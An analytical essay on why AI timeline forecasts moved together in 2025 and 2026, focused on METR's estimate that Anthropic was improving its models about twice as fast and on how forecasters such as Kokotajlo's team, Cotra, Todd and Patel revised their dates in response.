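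In 2022 the superforecasters had been far more skeptical of AI than the experts, and here they were slightly less skeptical. Two of the panel's earlier surveys, the first and the eighth, asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in nine months. Months of debate in the tournament had narrowed the gap much less. News about AI seems to have changed the superforecasters' views more than arguments did, which points to shared evidence more than to influence. But influence can't be ruled out, because the institute publishes each round of results and panelists can look up what the others said.

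Even when they imagine rapid AI progress, experts don't expect the world of *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of its expert panel's tenth survey, from June and July 2026. In the rapid scenario, panelists imagined that by 2030 AI would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert then expected rich countries' economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, against about 2 percent now, and saw only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. On this question the typical expert is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think society will hold back AI's effects however capable it becomes.

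The same assumption makes experts much more worried about disaster. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. The first figure is close to the superforecasters' final estimate in the 2022 tournament, and the second is close to the experts'. Some of the disagreement that remained after four months of argument may therefore have been about how fast AI would improve, but it can't all have been about that, since both sides in the 2023 follow-up expected powerful AI this century.

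The institute first presented one of the panel's best-known early results as the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different questions. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question above has a milder form of the same problem, because it too asks what panelists will agree on.

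Forecasters who were asked separately have still made the same mistakes. In the spring of 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of the year AI would complete coding tasks of three to four hours with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most. AI reached 40 percent a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

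The most widespread miss was on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, some 28 years after AI seems to have solved one. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Influence is an unlikely explanation for this, because the researchers, the superforecasters and the public do not take their views on mathematics from one another. Todd explains his own errors by saying that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new. Anyone who made the same reasonable guess from the same scores would have been wrong in the same direction, even without talking to anyone else.

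## Why many forecasts moved together in 2025 and 2026

During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project moved its dates for advanced AI later. In 2026 it moved them earlier, and on November 10 six members announced that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. Much of the November change stemmed from a single report about one company, which METR published on November 5.

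### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team forecasts several milestones, and switching from one to another can look like a changed forecast. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, because a company would have to prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI. AGI, as the team defines it, is even harder to build.

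| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

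Lifland's forecasts of 2035 and 2027, made a year apart, are for different milestones. The first is for AI that rivals top people at everything, and the second is for AI that rivals them only at AI research. Forecasts for a single milestone changed less. Between January and April 2026, both men moved their dates for an automated coder earlier by about a year and a half.

That shift came largely from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, dropped some flawed ones and found a much faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* put it at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The post also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of companies' computing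 budgets.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the new data into their model. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to AI Futures Project. If AI needed ten more doublings to automate coding, this would bring the date 15 months closer for Kokotajlo and 10 months closer for Lifland. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings his date about another six months closer.

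The team also admitted that some researchers it respects at AI companies had influenced it a little. These researchers kept saying, in public and in private, that AI would automate AI research even sooner than the team thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this little weight because many other researchers disagree, but they wrote that it "does count for something".

### What METR found at Anthropic

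METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

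METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share this view, but some disagreed.

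The best public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also depends on how typical the earlier period was. METR mentions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an invented example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if a normal rate for the earlier period would have been 13.5 points a year, progress became only about 1.4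 times as fast as normal.

Outsiders can't check the figure with public models. As Zvi points out, public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

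METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI still mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of working by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, people with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because making each employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

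The estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the index's focus on tasks a computer can score. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work. METR found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress within a year, but its researchers changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during the visit and aren't confident in that finding.

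### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. METR concedes that the public must therefore rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for such an important question. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to combine it into an overall conclusion.

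Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

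Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and a company may benefit from appearing to progress quickly. Anthropic supplied all the data and in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive. On the other hand, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, and a finding is more convincing when the evaluators didn't expect it.

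### From a doubling to a date in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's result into dates. They first estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give the same estimate whether the effects of AI and the other causes are added or multiplied. If they are added, progress that is 1.9 times as fast has a gain of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, which makes about 1.7 in total. If they are multiplied, the overall doubling gives 2 to the power of 0.8, which is also about 1.7. This figure is unrelated to the 1.7 that Anthropic reported with Haiku 5.5, which included all causes.

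METR's uncertainty about the overall speed-up makes AI's part uncertain too. Under the second calculation, AI's part is 1.2 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and 2.4 if the overall speed-up is 3. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its part would be 1.4.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's own model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. Such a speed-up also requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since experiments still need chips. If progress rose with the square root of research labor, for example, it would require the equivalent of 2.9 times the labor.

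Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Main input | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending gains in productivity | Estimates by people who use AI at work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
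| Extending the speed-up per benchmark point | Benchmark scores and assumptions about AI's past help | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | The assumption that better software can sustain an explosion by itself | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to matching futures | The 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods give 2027, but together they provide much less evidence than five independent methods would. Research taste and the restricted AI Futures Model both depend on the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The graph of automated research also comes from Anthropic, and Davidson's model gives 2027 only if we assume that the feedback loop can run on software alone. If the six methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent methods. Some of the methods are conservative in one respect, because they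 ignore any further speed-up from automation.

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date because its team kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later. Both results assume the estimates are right, so they don't help a reader decide how much to trust them.

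Suppose a reader accepts Kokotajlo's August model and gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4 percent chance. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 60 percent of the time if the speed-up were that large and 15 percent of the time if it were smaller. After METR's report, the reader should raise the 4 percent only to 14. To raise it much further, as the team did, the reader would have to consider METR's report more reliable than these figures imply or the August model less reliable. The team concluded that its model had been wrong and looked for the reasons, but found no firm explanation. It also warned that it had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes.

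The team estimates that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although most of the scenario's other predictions had been running late. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. If companies do, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2029 wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

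### Who moved and who didn't

| Forecaster | When | View | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's team | November 10 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report |
| Ajeya Cotra | After METR's report | Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" | METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy |
| Benjamin Todd | November | Plausibly near-full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's internal data |
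| Zvi Mowshowitz | After METR's report | Slightly faster progress and fewer bottlenecks than before | METR's report, after larger changes earlier |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13 | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years | AI's progress in mathematics |

Cotra, who made the influential 2020 forecast, now works at METR, so the comment on the threshold isn't an outside opinion on METR's work. The comment isn't a new timeline either. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

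Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does, and found that the result matched those of other methods. But Kokotajlo's team extrapolated from an Anthropic graph of the same kind, so Todd was partly comparing Anthropic's data with itself. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anyone who extends a line through such a steep rise will forecast full automation soon.

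Zvi thought METR's report should have surprised fewer people. Staff at the companies had been warning for months that their private information pointed to short timelines. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up with it. He thought people who changed their forecasts a lot in November had been making a mistake before then.

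Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* had also estimated that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa's figure was for individual researchers, not the company's overall progress.

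Ryan Greenblatt, who defined the expert-dominating milestone, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's central estimate is well above this range, but the low end of its uncertainty range is inside it. Greenblatt had also put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra all commented on that piece or discussed it with him, and he was still much more skeptical than Anthropic.

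Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives in its title the evidence that would change its author's mind. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if its entire technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, which the author thought very unlikely. METR's estimate doesn't clearly meet this condition, because in the square-root example the speed-up from AI was worth only 2.9 times the labor. Few forecasters say in advance what would change their minds, though doing so makes it much easier to rule out influence from other forecasters. Forecasters who change their view after the stated condition is met are probably responding to the evidence, but they may be following the crowd if it hasn't been met.

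Patel, a podcaster, gave a different reason from the others. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation. His date is 13 years later than the one from Kokotajlo's team, but it is for a much broader milestone than theirs, the automation of AI research. Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Members of Kokotajlo's team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar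 work would arrive before 2028. The disagreement is large, but neither side was certain about 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast doesn't depend on how fast models improve, so if they didn't change it after METR's report, we would learn little about the report. Naam's objection the same month is more informative, because he used data from OpenAI and Google instead of Anthropic.

Larger groups of forecasters would be a better test of how people outside this circle reacted. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey of its expert panel came about six months too early to include METR's findings. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked a more relevant question, which was how likely effective computing power was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If METR asked the same people again, it could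 see how far the news had moved them. However, some participants seem to have misunderstood the question the first time, and a clearer version would make the two rounds harder to compare.

### Testing the causes

The timing is consistent with forecasters responding to the same evidence. Kokotajlo's team posted five days after METR and said METR's report was the biggest single reason for its change. Without the report, the team would probably have stayed closer to its August dates. Zvi would have changed very little, because he had already made large changes. Patel's stated reason doesn't depend on METR's report, since anyone can look up what AI has proved.

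The mathematics is therefore the best candidate for separate evidence, but it supports a slightly different claim. It shows that AI has become very good at a difficult subject, while METR estimated how fast one company was improving. Both also depend on tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check. If AI is improving much more slowly at work without such answers, the forecasts by Patel and by Kokotajlo's team could both be too early.

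The same weakness affects the revisions of early 2026, which relied on METR's measurements of coding tasks. METR supplied the main evidence for both of the team's revisions that year, though the second used different data. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in several measures of AI ability around 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. It warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where answers are easier to verify.

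Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a check on signs of acceleration from before METR's report, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

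Influence is harder to find in the record. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for an automated coder were about two years apart in April, and by November both expected a superhuman AI researcher in the same year. They had read the same report and then spent the next five days writing a post together. Their team still disagreed about how soon AI could do all white-collar work, with probabilities of 35 and 65 percent, so they hadn't all adopted one person's view. Private forecasts from before they wrote the post would show how much their discussions contributed to their agreement.

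Company researchers may also have influenced forecasters earlier. The team had been hearing from them since at least the spring, and Zvi took their warnings seriously before METR confirmed them. The researchers had seen private data, so believing them may have been sensible. But when METR later reported on data from one of the same companies, anyone who had already changed their forecast because of what Anthropic's staff said was partly hearing the same evidence again.

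On the public record, METR's report explains most of the November revision by Kokotajlo's team, and both Cotra and Todd relied on the report or on other data from Anthropic. Patel's change looks mostly separate. Forecasters' influence on one another probably explains the least, though private conversations leave few traces and could have mattered more than the record shows. The team, Cotra and Todd amount to little more than one source for the claim that AI is greatly speeding up its own development. McCandlish said that Anthropic would also publish its own analysis, but if that finds a doubling too, it will add little because it will draw on the same data. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google would be much better evidence, whatever it found.
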